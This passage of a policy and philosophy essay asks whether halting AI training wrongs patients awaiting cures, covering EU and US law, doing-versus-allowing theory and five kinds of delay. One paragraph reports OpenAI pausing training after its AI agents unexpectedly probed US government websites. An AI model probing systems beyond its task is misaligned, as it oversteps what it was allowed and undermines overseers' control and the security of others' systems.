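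The Act contains two exemptions for research. Article 2(6) excludes AI systems and models developed and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development on AI models before the developer puts them on the market or into service, even if the developer intends to sell them.

A company that trains a general-purpose model for paying customers can't easily use Article 2(6), because science isn't the model's sole purpose. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, reads Article 2(6) as a narrow exception. Article 2(8) gives the company more protection, though less for the most powerful models, which the Act classes as posing *systemic risk*. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a set of official questions and answers, explains when a company that builds a model into its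 own system has put that model on the market. It exempts some purely internal uses, but not for models with systemic risk. The legal publisher Lexis+ reported that the Commission also recognises that some duties apply during development. Companies must document a model's training and testing, reduce sources of systemic risk, and notify the regulator if they expect the model to exceed the Act's threshold for computing power.

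Academics can also lose their protection. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) warns that the drafters failed to account for AI researchers' common practice of publishing material alongside their papers on open platforms such as GitHub and Hugging Face. According to HealthManagement, a hospital trial can count as real-world testing, which the Act covers, while purely technical checks may still count as development. The recital also requires all research to follow recognised ethical and professional standards (AI Act Explorer).

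A rule that applies only from a model's release leaves researchers largely free and restricts what companies can offer. If it kept a useful medical system off the market, a patient could complain that the government had limited her own freedom to accept it, and her complaint wouldn't depend on anyone else's freedom. People who want a halt on training will think such a rule starts too late, because they fear that a model could cause a catastrophe while its developer uses it internally or after someone steals it. The EU's early duties for the most powerful models partly address this concern, but they don't forbid anyone to train a model.

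### The right to compute

Some American politicians have tried to protect AI development without relying on the freedom of science. They have proposed "right to compute" laws, under which people may own and use computers and software, including AI, unless the government can justify a restriction. Montana enacted the first in April 2025.

The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) derives a right to compute from the state constitution's protections for property and free expression. The Act protects a company as an owner and user of computers, whether or not the company does research, so its protection doesn't depend on whether commercial training counts as science. California voters had instead protected research itself in 2004, when they approved a law that established "a right to conduct stem cell research".

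Montana requires any restriction on using computational resources for lawful purposes that infringes those two rights to be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest". MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* identifies this as strict scrutiny, the most demanding test that American courts apply to government action.

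The Act allows some restrictions for safety. It defines a compelling interest as one "of the highest order in protecting the public" that the government can't achieve by less restrictive means. Its examples include addressing fraud, harmful deepfakes and nuisances from data centres. Catastrophic risk isn't among them, but the list isn't exhaustive. The preamble also mentions industry leaders' concern that some uses of powerful computers may pose a high risk to public health and safety. A court would surely accept that preventing mass deaths is a compelling interest. The state would find it harder to prove that a halt was "demonstrably necessary", because much of the evidence about future models consists of forecasts.

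Legislators changed the safety provisions before passing the Act. An earlier Montana Legislature draft allowed restrictions only for compelling interests "in public health or safety". It also required operators to be able to shut down AI systems that control critical infrastructure, such as power grids. The final version allows restrictions for a wider range of interests but replaces the shutdown requirement with a duty to write a risk management policy.

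If the state made it a crime to train models above a certain size, it could argue that such training no longer served "lawful purposes" and had lost the Act's protection. A court would probably reject this argument, since accepting it would leave the Act protecting almost nothing. But the Act binds only state and local government, so it wouldn't affect a halt ordered by the federal government.

The Ohio General Assembly's *Ohio Right to Compute Act* would protect the "use, development, deployment, or possession" of computational resources, which covers training more clearly than Montana's "own or make use of". It would bind state agencies and local governments but not the legislature, so Ohio's lawmakers could still pass a halt. A committee has approved the bill, but the full House had not passed it by August 2026, according to the Ohio House's *House Bill 392*. New Hampshire's House passed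 a similar bill in March 2026, but the Senate sent it for further study in May, according to the New Hampshire General Court's *HB1124* (2026), and it did not become law.

Supporters of these bills object to licensing as well as to bans. Taylor Barkley and Chinault of the Abundance Institute, which advocates such laws, argue that a government infringes the right when it makes a start-up get approval for software simply because the software uses advanced AI. They want states to regulate harmful conduct rather than computing capacity. This approach works for fraud, which a state can punish afterwards, but not for a catastrophe that leaves nobody to punish or compensate.

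Patients appear in their case mainly through a story about a Japanese bakery owner who wanted to solve a problem at the checkout and inadvertently helped to save cancer patients. Those patients benefited from a freedom that someone else exercised. If the bakery had been in Montana and the state had restricted its software, the owner could have relied on the Right to Compute Act, but the patients probably could not have, unless they used the software themselves. The Act covers restrictions on use by an owner "or invitees", which might include someone whom a company allows to use its AI model, but hardly someone waiting for a discovery that others might make with it.

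## Is blocking a future cure closer to killing or to failing to save?

In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen wrote that any slowing of AI will lead to deaths. He called deaths that AI could have prevented, had it not been blocked, "a form of murder". If he is right, the patient's complaint against the halt is about as strong as any complaint against a government could be. Many supporters of a pause would answer that at worst the halt fails to save her.

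Two commenters argued about this in 2026 on LessWrong, an online forum where many readers worry about catastrophic risk from AI. They were discussing *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, in which the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) considers only the interests of people alive today and finds that they might gain from AI even at a high risk of catastrophe. One commenter welcomed the paper and added that a pause "would likely cause grave harm" to billions of living people by delaying medical progress. The other replied that delayed medical progress is only "a forgone benefit".

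The supporter of faster AI compared a government that forcibly stops AI companies from speeding up medicine to someone who holds a gun to a surgeon's head to stop her from saving your life. The supporter argued that both harm patients, and that someone who merely chooses not to advance medicine is in a different position.

The critic replied that a cancer patient can sue the factory whose carcinogen made her ill, but not a scientist who retired a year short of finding the cure or an agency that refused a grant. She can also sue a surgeon who abandons her on the operating table, so an act doesn't have to involve force to be a harm. The critic added that people have no right to the results of scientists' work unless public funds have already paid for it, and that most people blame the disease when a sick person dies. The critic conceded that someone who dies suffers a harm, but denied that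 the regulators would be responsible for it. The wording mattered to the critic because a harmful policy has to meet a higher standard than one that fails to avert harm.

American law is less favourable to the critic than the examples suggest. In *Soldano v. O'Daniels* (1983), a man with a gun threatened another man in a California saloon, and a customer went to a nearby bar for help. The bartender there would neither call the police nor let the customer use the phone, and the gunman killed his victim. A state appeals court allowed the victim's son to sue, drawing on a general rule that someone who wrongly stops a third person from giving necessary aid can be liable for the result. As usually stated, the rule requires that the third person was giving the aid or was ready to give it. A company about to train a general-purpose model isn't ready to give this patient anything, so she would probably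 lose, even though the law allows some suits over a blocked rescue.

The point about scientists' labour doesn't settle the matter either, because the drowning man could complain that someone blocked his rescue even if he had no right to the swimmer's help. The retired scientist and the grant agency withheld only their own work and money, while the government stopped other people from providing theirs.

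### Why harming is thought harder to justify

The critic's higher standard is Philippa Foot's ranking of negative rights above positive ones, which she supported with two imaginary rescues. In the first, rescuers driving to save five people from drowning have to leave one person elsewhere to drown. In the second, they can reach the five only by driving over a man trapped on the road. In both cases five people are saved and one dies, yet most people think the rescuers may carry on in the first and must stop in the second. Foot argued that the man on the road has a right against interference, whereas the person left to drown and the five each have only a claim to help.

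Foot also distinguished doing from allowing by the agent's role in the chain of events that leads to the harm. Doing harm means starting the chain or keeping it going, while allowing harm means letting an existing chain continue, either by not stepping in or by removing an obstacle, as pulling out a plug lets water drain away.

Foot's two ideas seem to give different answers about the halt. In terms of the chain of events, the halt only allows the patient's death, because the government did not start her disease and at most removed an obstacle to it by stopping AI research. But the halt also looks like a breach of the duty of non-interference, since the government interfered with research that might have saved her.

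Warren Quinn's view has a similar difficulty. He sorted cases by whether the harm comes from something the agent does or fails to do, and ordering a halt is plainly doing something. But he gave negative rights priority because a person's body and mind are hers, so she should have the main say over what others do to them. If other people could override her whenever this would do more good, her body would in effect belong to the community. The halt does nothing to the patient's body. She wants a say over whether other people may do research, and Quinn's reason gives little support to that claim.

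The patient also can't win the argument just by pointing out that the government acted. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives Jonathan Bennett's example of a potential benefactor who calls her attorney and cancels a payment, so that a child starves. She acted, but arguably she only let the child die.

### Hanser's third category

The philosopher Matthew Hanser argued in 1999 that the choice between killing and letting die is too simple, because it leaves out preventing people from being saved. Suppose Y's car is heading for a cliff, and a rock in its path would stop it. X moves the rock, and Y goes over the edge and dies. X took away something that was about to save Y's life. This differs from killing Y, as X would have done by pushing the car over, and from merely letting Y die, as X would have done if there had been no rock and he had not bothered to roll one into place.

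Hanser thinks X harmed Y. Being stopped by the rock would have benefited Y, and by preventing this, X infringed one of Y's negative rights. This favours the supporter of faster AI. But Hanser also thinks that, other things being equal, preventing a rescue is just as objectionable as letting someone die.

Other things are often not equal. Hanser counts switching off a patient's life support as preventing her from being saved, and says it matters greatly who does it, why and by what authority. If an heir does it to get her money, people naturally call it killing, and Hanser agrees that some preventions are as bad as typical killings. The gunman who threatens a surgeon probably strikes us as a killer partly because he seems to want the patient dead. He also wrongs the surgeon. A government that orders a halt wants to prevent a catastrophe and would be glad if the patient recovered. It does thwart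 the companies, though, and Hanser sets such cases aside because they involve two possible victims, the person who dies and the would-be rescuer. The rock is therefore a better case for working out what the patient herself can complain of, since nobody had put it there to help.

Hanser thinks preventing a rescue is no worse than letting someone die, even though preventing a rescue infringes a negative right, as killing does, and letting die infringes a positive one. If Hanser is right, philosophers can't explain why killing is worse than letting die by saying that negative rights are more stringent than positive ones.

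Hanser suggests that the moral difference depends on what each right is a right *to*. He distinguishes a right to continued life from a right to life-saving aid. The right to aid has a positive half (others should provide the aid) and a negative half (others should not keep it from you). The right to continued life has only a negative half, because nobody can give an existing person continued life. Someone who throws a life preserver to a swimmer only gives her something she needs to stay alive. On this suggestion, killing is worse than withholding or blocking aid because the right to continued life is more stringent than both halves of the right to aid, even though the victim dies in each case.

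This would be a serious setback for the patient. On Hanser's view, she could accuse the government of stopping her treatment, but that accusation would be about aid, and no more serious than accusing it of not giving her what she needs.

Preventing a rescue may be worse than letting someone die. Hanser suggests that the moral difference between killing and preventing a rescue may explain a puzzle about a man in a crowd who is being shot at. The man may duck, even though the bullet will then hit the person behind him, but he may not grab that person and use her as a shield. Ducking removes an obstacle that would have saved her, whereas using her as a shield kills her. The example gives Hanser's explanation some support, but the obstacle is the man's own body, which he surely doesn't have to leave in the line of fire. If a stranger were sheltering behind a steel plate and he pulled it away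 to shelter behind it himself, many people would think that much closer to killing her.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a test that Frances Kamm applies to a different pair of cases, in which one man drowns a child and another watches a child drown. She asks what losses we could impose on each man to bring the child back, and thinks we could impose more on the man who drowned the child. The same test seems to count against Hanser. If bringing Y back required someone's savings, it would be natural to ask more of a man who had moved the rock than of one who had not rolled a rock into place.

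Perhaps, then, preventing a rescue is somewhat worse than letting die. Hanser argues that the explanation in terms of negative and positive rights still fails as long as killing is worse than preventing a rescue, because both infringe negative rights but differ in seriousness. That difference is also enough to reject Andreessen's charge, since a halt could wrong patients more than a stingy health budget does and still be much less serious than murder.

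### Whose aid is it?

The steel plate example suggests that it matters who provided the protection and whom it belongs to. Jeff McMahan examined this in *Killing, Letting Die, and Withdrawing Aid* (1993). A man jumps from a burning building, and a firefighter puts up a net to catch him. McMahan says that if the man's enemy takes the net away, the enemy kills him. But if the firefighter moves the net to catch two other people who have jumped, the firefighter only lets the man die, because he is withdrawing his own aid before it has taken effect. A rescuer can still kill by withdrawing aid that is complete. In another of McMahan's examples, a worker seals a pipe that is leaking poison into the water supply, then kills the people who drink the water by removing the seal a year later.

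Hanser's third category would cover the enemy who removes the net, so he and McMahan would classify the act differently, though it is dreadful on either view. The difference matters more for AI. If the AI companies agreed to stop training, they would be like the firefighter, withdrawing their own help. The government is stopping other people's help, which puts it uncomfortably close to the enemy on McMahan's scheme. But the enemy removed a net from beneath a falling man, while the government is stopping the development of a technology that somebody might one day use to find a cure.

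Fiona Woollard, in *Doing and Allowing Harm* (2015), gives more weight to ownership. If I remove a barrier that belongs to the person it protects, I do her harm, but if the barrier is mine, I only allow harm by taking it back. She argues that nothing truly belongs to a person if others may damage it at will or demand it whenever they need it more. The ban on doing harm protects people from such damage, and the permission to allow harm protects them from such demands. Hanser puts all removals of this sort into one category, whereas Woollard's answer would depend on who owned the rock.

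The research behind a future cure doesn't belong to the patient, or to the government unless the government paid for it, so the halt resembles neither of Woollard's clear cases. But her account partly explains the critic's exception for publicly funded science. If a patient's taxes helped pay for a nearly finished treatment, she has some claim to call it hers, and a government that shelves it takes away something she helped to buy. She has no such claim to a model that a company would have trained with its investors' money.

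Walen (1995), in *Doing, Allowing, and Disabling*, argues that negative claims take priority because people have the authority to lead their own lives, which includes taking their own risks. In one example, two people each invest $1,000 on equally sound advice, and a year later one has gained $500 and the other has lost $500. The loser can't demand the winner's gain to make up for bad luck. Walen extends this to health and life, arguing that a claim to go on enjoying a good in peace is stronger than a claim to acquire it or get it back, even when the person who lacks it is not at fault.

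The patient is claiming her health back, which looks like the weaker kind of claim. But she can fairly reply that she isn't asking to take anything from the healthy. She is more like a losing investor when the government forbids a willing friend from giving him $500. Nothing in the story of the two investors justifies forbidding the gift. The government needs another reason, and in the patient's case it argues that the gift might kill other people.

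### Are the cures in prospect?

Hanser's third category has a condition: X prevents Y from being saved only if a rescue was "actually in the offing", so that Y would have been saved if nothing had got in the way. In a variation of the story with a bomb, Y would have died even if X had left the rock alone, so X may have risked harming Y but didn't deprive Y of a rescue. But if somebody else would have moved the rock had X not done so, X does harm Y, however certain it was that the other person would have acted. By the same reasoning, a government can't excuse a halt by arguing that another authority would have blocked the cure anyway. But if the cure would have failed in trials, the halt did not prevent the patient's rescue.

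*Machines of Loving Grace*, a 2024 essay by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, predicted that AI could compress a century of scientific progress into a decade. According to *I'd Rather Risk Cancer Than See AI Move This Fast*, Amodei thought this might cut cancer deaths by 95 percent. Its author, a professor of AI whom Amodei once mentored, admits that this ought to sound appealing.

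AI systems can also design new proteins that attach to a chosen target in the body, which is often an early step towards a drug. In 2025 Insilico Medicine published trial results for rentosertib, a drug it had developed with AI to treat idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a usually fatal scarring of the lungs. The trial followed 71 patients for 12 weeks. On average, those on the highest dose could breathe out about 98 millilitres more air than before, while those on a placebo lost about 20 millilitres. A trial of this size can't show that the drug prolongs life, but a patient with the disease could reasonably say that a treatment was on its way, and that anyone who stopped the next trial would be taking it away from her.

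The halt would leave that trial alone and affect only treatments that need models nobody has trained yet. Researchers would have to use such a model to find a candidate drug, then test it in the laboratory and in human trials, which usually last years and which most candidates fail. No single patient can show that one of these treatments would have saved her. Her case may still meet Hanser's condition, which concerns what would have happened and doesn't require anyone to have known it, but a complaint she can't support is of little use to her.

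Barnett (2026), in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, argues on behalf of patients as a group. He estimates that delaying AI by a decade would mean nearly a billion deaths from disease and ageing that rapid medical advances might have prevented. This looks too high. Bostrom puts deaths from all causes at 170,000 a day, or about 620 million in ten years, and AI would not have saved all of those people. But the toll could be very large even on much more modest assumptions. If a one-year halt delayed by a year treatments that would save one in a hundred of the people who die, about 620,000 more people would die. A government could hardly be certain that no one stood to be rescued, so it would risk preventing many rescues without knowing whose.

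Barnett argues that better medical AI alone would probably not cure cancer or reverse ageing, because medical progress depends on so much else. He was replying to a reader who had suggested something like a compromise in which general-purpose models are halted but medical AI continues. More spending on medical research in 1925 would not have put MRI machines into hospitals, because the machines needed industries that did not exist yet, such as large-scale helium liquefaction. He expects general-purpose AI agents, which could do many kinds of human work, to contribute far more to health than specialised AI tools such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins.

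If he is right, exempting medical AI would not preserve most of what the patient hopes for. But his reply also makes her rescue more remote, because her cure would depend on AI agents first transforming manufacturing and much of the rest of the economy, whereas the rock is already lying in the road.

### The comparison with drug approval

Regulators already keep possible cures from patients, and the philosopher Jessica Flanigan thinks this wrongs them. Her argument in *Pharmaceutical Freedom* (2017) starts from informed consent, which lets a competent adult refuse a treatment even if she will die without it, because decisions about her body are hers. Flanigan argues that for the same reasons an adult may choose to take a drug that officials consider too dangerous or haven't finished assessing. In her view, officials should certify drugs and publish what they know, but leave the choice to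 patients. On this view, a dying patient who can't buy an unapproved drug can object to the interference even if the state has no duty to supply the drug. A US appeals court rejected a constitutional version of this claim in the Abigail Alliance case.

Flanigan's argument fits the patient's case better than the gunman and surgeon examples do, because it concerns a government with good intentions. It also addresses Quinn's concern, because the patient is claiming a say over her own body. But the argument is strongest when a drug already exists and someone is willing to sell it, so a government could accept everything in Flanigan's book and still order the halt.

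The larger difference is who bears the risk. Someone who takes an untested cancer drug mainly endangers herself, and Flanigan objects to officials protecting people from their own choices. Flanigan treats antibiotics differently because misusing them helps breed resistant bacteria that can infect others. A government that halts AI training for fear of a catastrophe is also citing a risk to others.

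### When the rescue endangers other people

In the LessWrong exchange, a reader pointed out that the comparison with a blocked cure assumes that developing the cure has no substantial side effects on others, "which is the whole point of the AI debate". The supporter of faster AI acknowledged that the case for acceleration depended largely on the risk being low.

The danger matters even if preventing a rescue counts as harming. Hanser considers someone who can bring life-saving medicine to five people only by dislodging the rock from the path of Y's car. If dislodging it is morally equivalent to letting Y die, he may do it, just as Foot's rescuers may leave one person to drown while they save five. A government that blocks a cure to protect a larger number of people could defend itself the same way.

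Walen offers the government another defence, which doesn't depend on Hanser's third category. He thinks negative claims normally outweigh positive ones, but he makes an exception for people he calls disablers. Roughly, a disabler is someone whose claim, if respected, would stop us from saving people we could have saved had she not been there. A patient whose right ruled out the halt would fit this description. If nobody were ill, the government could protect the public by stopping the training, and it doesn't use her illness to do so. Her claim might then give way even if it is negative. This takes Walen's principle further than he took it, since he left cases of risk aside for simplicity.

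Without some such exception, Foot's ranking would have an odd result. The people the models endanger have a negative claim against the companies, but their claim to the government's protection is positive. If the patient's claim against the government is negative and negative claims always win, the government would have to let the companies train models that might kill everyone, including her. Foot did not think negative rights always win, and Walen doubts that they would forbid killing one person to save a whole city.

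A government might go further and deny that the patient has any claim to a rescue that endangers others. If a surgeon is about to save her by taking organs from an unwilling donor, someone who stops the surgeon prevents the rescue but doesn't wrong the patient. But an ambulance on its way to her also endangers other people, and we don't think a passer-by may block the road just because the driver might hit someone. The surgeon would certainly kill the donor, while the ambulance adds slightly to risks that pedestrians already accept. How much the patient can complain about a halt therefore depends on whether training the next model is more like taking the organs or driving the ambulance.

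The patient would also be among the victims of a catastrophe, so the halt might save her life as well as deny her a cure. Hanser discusses a case in which X gives a man a slow poison that will kill him in six months. A second man had planned to shoot the victim that day, but gives up the plan on hearing about the poison. The victim gains six months of life, but X has still harmed him, and the benefit doesn't make the poisoning any less objectionable. Hanser allows that X might have been justified if poisoning was the only way to stop the shooting and X did it to prolong the victim's life. A government that orders a halt does mean to protect the patient along with everyone else, but it is much harder to show that a halt is the only way to do so. The professor who would rather risk cancer than see AI move so fast accepts a similar trade, but can accept it only on their own behalf.

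## Which restrictions on AI interfere, and which only withhold support?

A government order is only one way to slow AI. Companies can delay their own work, and governments can withdraw money, demand licences or sign treaties. Any of these could deprive the patient of the same cure, but only some of them interfere with anyone.

Suppose a company is about to train a model that scientists would use to find a treatment for her disease. If the training starts on time, the treatment reaches hospitals in 2035. If it starts a year late, the treatment arrives in 2036, and she dies in the meantime. The year could be lost in five ways:

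- The company decides to wait.
- The government ends a subsidy, and the company needs a year to raise the money elsewhere.
- The government requires a licence or a waiting period, which takes a year.
- The government bans the training for a year.
- Several states agree by treaty to ban it for a year.

She loses the same thing in each case. Whether she can say "You stopped what was coming to me" or only "You did not give me what I need" depends on who caused the delay and whether they forced anyone to comply.

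### A company delays its own training

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) recalls that he started out as a biologist hoping to find better treatments for major diseases, and calls a general pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He also announces that Anthropic has delayed its next model. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the company put off pretraining, the first main stage of training, by at least six weeks. The delay was mainly to allow time to secure the model's weights (the numbers a thief would need to copy it) and improve its alignment (how reliably it acts as its developers intend). Amodei said that no security incident prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary.

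Nobody forced Anthropic to wait, and its rivals remained free to train models, so the patient can't claim that anyone interfered. If she argues that Anthropic ought to help her, she is making a positive claim, and the Covenant's duties fall on states.

OpenAI also chose to pause training of its latest models in September 2026. Condon (2026) writes in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that the news came hours after the company disclosed that its AI agents had acted unexpectedly while searching federal websites. The pause lasted 11 days, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026).

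A company might call a delay voluntary when it is giving in to a threat. If officials had privately told OpenAI to stop or face a ban, the patient could fairly blame the government. There is little sign that they did. Lawmakers were pressing AI companies to slow down, but President Trump told reporters the same week that the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

The safety accord that Trump and six AI companies signed that month is harder to classify. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. But Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House is considering whether to give it legal force, and a company that signs to prevent a law is not entirely free to refuse. Still, controls and audits need not delay training, so the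 patient has little to complain about.

### A government ends a subsidy

When a government stops paying for a model, the company may still train it with other funding, without penalty. The U.S. Supreme Court reasoned similarly in *Harris v. McRae* (1980), a case about a public health programme for the poor that paid for childbirth but not for most abortions. It held that the government may not put obstacles in the way of a woman's choice but "need not remove those not of its own creation", and it counted poverty among these. On that reasoning, ending the subsidy only withholds support.

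But the patient's positive complaint may be quite strong. In General Comment 25, the Committee adopts a strong presumption against *retrogressive measures*, or steps backwards in fulfilling the right to science, such as removing programmes that the development of science needs. A state that funded AI research and then stopped therefore has more to justify than one that never funded it. The state could reply that it now spends the money on other medical research, and that the patient's right to share in the benefits of science is not a right to one company's model.

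A government can also use money to apply pressure. Suppose it threatens to end all of a university's medical grants if the university's computer scientists train a large model. Training the model would not be a crime, but the government would be using its support for one activity to control another. This is much closer to interference than ending a grant for the model itself.

### A government requires a wait or a licence

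Amodei proposes a law that would bar a company, for perhaps 60 to 90 days, from using a significantly more capable frontier model to improve the capabilities of later ones (quoted in Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). An agency could extend the period substantially. The law would interfere with any company that wanted to use its new model sooner. In the meantime, Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait of its own, which coerces nobody.

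But the law would restrict less than the phrase "waiting period" suggests. A company could still train the model and supply it to medical researchers immediately, unless the government blocked its release. The patient would lose time because subsequent models would be delayed.

It is uncertain how much time the patient would lose. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used a computer model of AI progress built by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. They found that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence, AI that far surpasses people, by about four months, and that a 14-day wait would delay it by 37 days. Lifland, who works at the project, estimates that Anthropic's six-week delay in pretraining will put off dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, since the company's research continues. Neither forecast is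 about cures, but they suggest that a delay in training and the resulting delay in its benefits can be very different lengths, so the patient can't assume that she would lose a year if training waited a year.

A licence goes further, because the company may not proceed until an official agrees. A bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled in September 2026 includes something like a licence. Companies would have to submit plans before developing advanced AI and get final approval before releasing it to the public, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Like other rules on release, the approval requirement could limit the patient's own freedom to accept what a company offers, while the duty to submit plans would restrain only the company.

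### A government bans the training

The same bill would ban outright the development and deployment of superintelligence, according to Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. They define superintelligence to include AI that matches human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks. People who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face a "corporate death penalty", which usually means forced dissolution. The bill is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, as Cappelletti (2026) reports in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*.

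This plainly interferes with the companies and their engineers. The sponsors reply that they are holding the companies to their word. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, notes that Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic each said they would stop or pause if their technology outran their safeguards. But a company that makes such a promise still gets to judge when that has happened, and it hasn't agreed to let a court send its engineers to prison.

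For other advanced AI, the bill would impose a temporary pause until a new federal agency is "up and running" and has written its rules. The length of the pause would therefore depend on how soon the government provides a working agency. If Congress passed the pause and then refused to fund the agency, the patient could make both of her complaints, because the government would be forbidding the training and withholding the only means of making it legal.

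Casar said the bill would not pause all AI, and he spoke hopefully of "medical breakthroughs". The new agency would also supervise the destruction of any existing superintelligence, even one that a hospital was using to treat patients.

The *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025), organised by the Future of Life Institute, calls for a prohibition on building superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and strong public support for doing it. The statement has no legal force, so it does not interfere with anyone. If a government made it law, it would be a ban, but the public, including patients, would have some say over when it ended.

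### States agree on a treaty

A treaty ban would normally apply to an engineer only once her government passed a law to implement it. Until then, the treaty would bind the government, and she could go on working. After that, the treaty would affect her in the same way as a national ban. It may be worse for the patient, because under one country's ban she can still hope that a foreign company will train the model, which a worldwide treaty would be designed to prevent.

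No such treaty is in force. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns that superintelligence could cause human extinction, published a draft agreement in 2025. Under it, the United States and China would lead a coalition that limited the scale of AI training and banned research leading towards superintelligence, while people kept access to current AI. The Sanders and Casar bill would make it US policy to seek agreements of this kind. In September 2026, Trump and President Xi Jinping of China agreed to something much more modest. Condon reports that they would share information about AI dangers and coordinate on safety, which by itself does not stop anyone's research.

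### Is leaving AI alone a neutral baseline?

So far the baseline for all five delays has been the policy in force the day before. No government with an AI industry leaves AI alone, though opponents of restrictions often have that baseline in mind.

In 2022, the US government set aside $39 billion to encourage companies to build and equip chip factories in the country. Courts decide what AI companies may use as training data. In *Bartz v. Anthropic* (2025), a federal judge allowed Anthropic to train on books it had lawfully bought, but not to keep a library of pirated ones. A stricter ruling on bought books might have delayed the patient's cure, but few people would say that authors who enforced their copyright were interfering with her treatment.

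Data centres need building permits and connections to the electricity grid. TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) reports that Trump supports building more of them. Noor's *Bernie Sanders and AOC introduce bill to pause building of new datacenters* describes a proposed moratorium on their construction. The moratorium interferes with the builders if the baseline is that landowners may build what they like, but it only withholds permission if the baseline is that anyone who wants as much electricity as a small city needs the public's permission.

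Taxes raise the same difficulty. Many American states exempt data centres from sales tax. If a state ended its exemption, the companies could call this a new tax on AI, and the state could say it had stopped giving them a favour that other businesses don't get.

Governments already slow AI on purpose, mostly in countries other than their own. Since 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China. According to Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Amodei opposes a pause but wants to keep these controls and supports three further bills on chips. A patient in Shanghai whose cure came a year late because of the controls would lose as much as a patient in Boston whose cure came a year late because of a ban. Someone who objects to a ban because it delays cures should be troubled by the controls too, or explain why the patient in Shanghai matters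 less.

Competition law may even push companies to go faster than they want to, because it generally forbids rivals to agree to limit what they produce. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has discussed a voluntary pause coordinated with other AI labs. If the labs agreed to one, a government that kept enforcing its existing laws might have to stop it. This may be one reason OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* asks governments to "facilitate monitoring and coordination".

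Cass Sunstein described the general mistake in *Lochner's Legacy* (1987). In the early twentieth century, American judges struck down laws on wages and working hours as interference with freedom of contract. Sunstein argued that they had treated the existing distribution of property as natural, although it was a product of law. In his view, this led them to see a minimum wage as government action and low wages as the result of government inaction.

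### Does every right need government support?

If "leaving AI alone" depends on so much public help, perhaps the distinction between negative and positive rights is confused. Henry Shue argued in *Basic Rights* (1980) that the distinction can't support the usual view that some rights require only restraint. People who claim a right to physical security want protection as well as restraint, and protection requires police, courts and prisons.

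Conversely, Shue argued that a right to subsistence can require restraint more than aid. He imagined a landowner in a poor village who grows the black beans his neighbours depend on for protein. A man from the capital offers him a contract to grow flowers for export, with equipment that lets him manage with two hired workers instead of six. Other landowners in the region sign too, the price of beans soars, and the children of a worker who has lost his job go hungry. Because the family had been feeding itself, it needed somebody to prevent the contract or limit the damage rather than give it charity.

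Anthropic's delay resembles the landowner's choice in that nobody attacked the people who might lose by it. But the patient, unlike the villagers with their beans, would not be losing something she already had. Shue's list of subsistence needs also gives her little support, since it includes food, shelter and minimal preventive health care but hardly a treatment that nobody has discovered.

Stephen Holmes and Sunstein went further in *The Cost of Rights* (1999), arguing that all legal rights are positive because none of them exists in practice unless taxpayers fund its enforcement. They began with a 1995 wildfire on Long Island, where public fire crews saved expensive houses. Even though the owners might think of property as a right to be left alone, theirs would have been worth little that day without the government's help. An AI company similarly relies on police to protect its data centres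 and on courts to enforce its contracts for chips and electricity.

Critics reply that the cost of enforcing a right doesn't determine its content. Enforcing a prisoner's right not to be tortured may require paying for inspectors, cameras and lawyers, but the guard's duty is still not to torture him, and fulfilling that duty costs nothing. Frank Cross, in *The Error of Positive Rights* (2001), suggested asking whether a right would be fulfilled automatically if there were no government. An engineer's right not to be imprisoned by the state for training a model passes this test, but a right to free medical treatment does not.

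This reply seems correct, and Shue's own view leaves room for it. He applied the distinction to duties instead of rights, saying that each basic right brings duties to avoid depriving people, to protect them from deprivation and to aid those who are deprived. The UN's duties to respect, protect and fulfil derive from this scheme. So a ban and a subsidy cut can still breach different duties, even if the right to science requires public spending in both cases. But Shue, Holmes and Sunstein do undermine the idea that a government meets its obligations as long as it doesn't interfere with AI.

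### Which classifications survive?

Robert Nozick's essay *Coercion* (1969) helps show which of the five delays keep their classification when the baseline changes. He distinguished threats from offers by asking whether a proposal makes someone worse off than she would be in the normal and expected course of events. If a government tells a company "Wait, or lose your subsidy," whether that is a threat depends on whether the company would normally have received the subsidy. "Wait, or go to prison" is a threat on any plausible baseline, because the engineer would not otherwise have been in prison.

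| Cause of the delay | Compared with yesterday's policy | Compared with a government that gives AI no help | Penalty for going ahead? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company waits | Company withholds its own work | Company withholds its own work | No |
| Subsidy ends | Company loses support | Company loses nothing | No |
| Legal wait or licence | Company loses a freedom | Company loses a freedom | Yes |
| Ban | Company loses a freedom | Company loses a freedom | Yes |
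| Treaty ban | Company loses a freedom | Company loses a freedom | Yes, once it is national law |

Only the subsidy changes its classification. A law that merely refuses a building permit or ends a tax exemption would be about as unstable.

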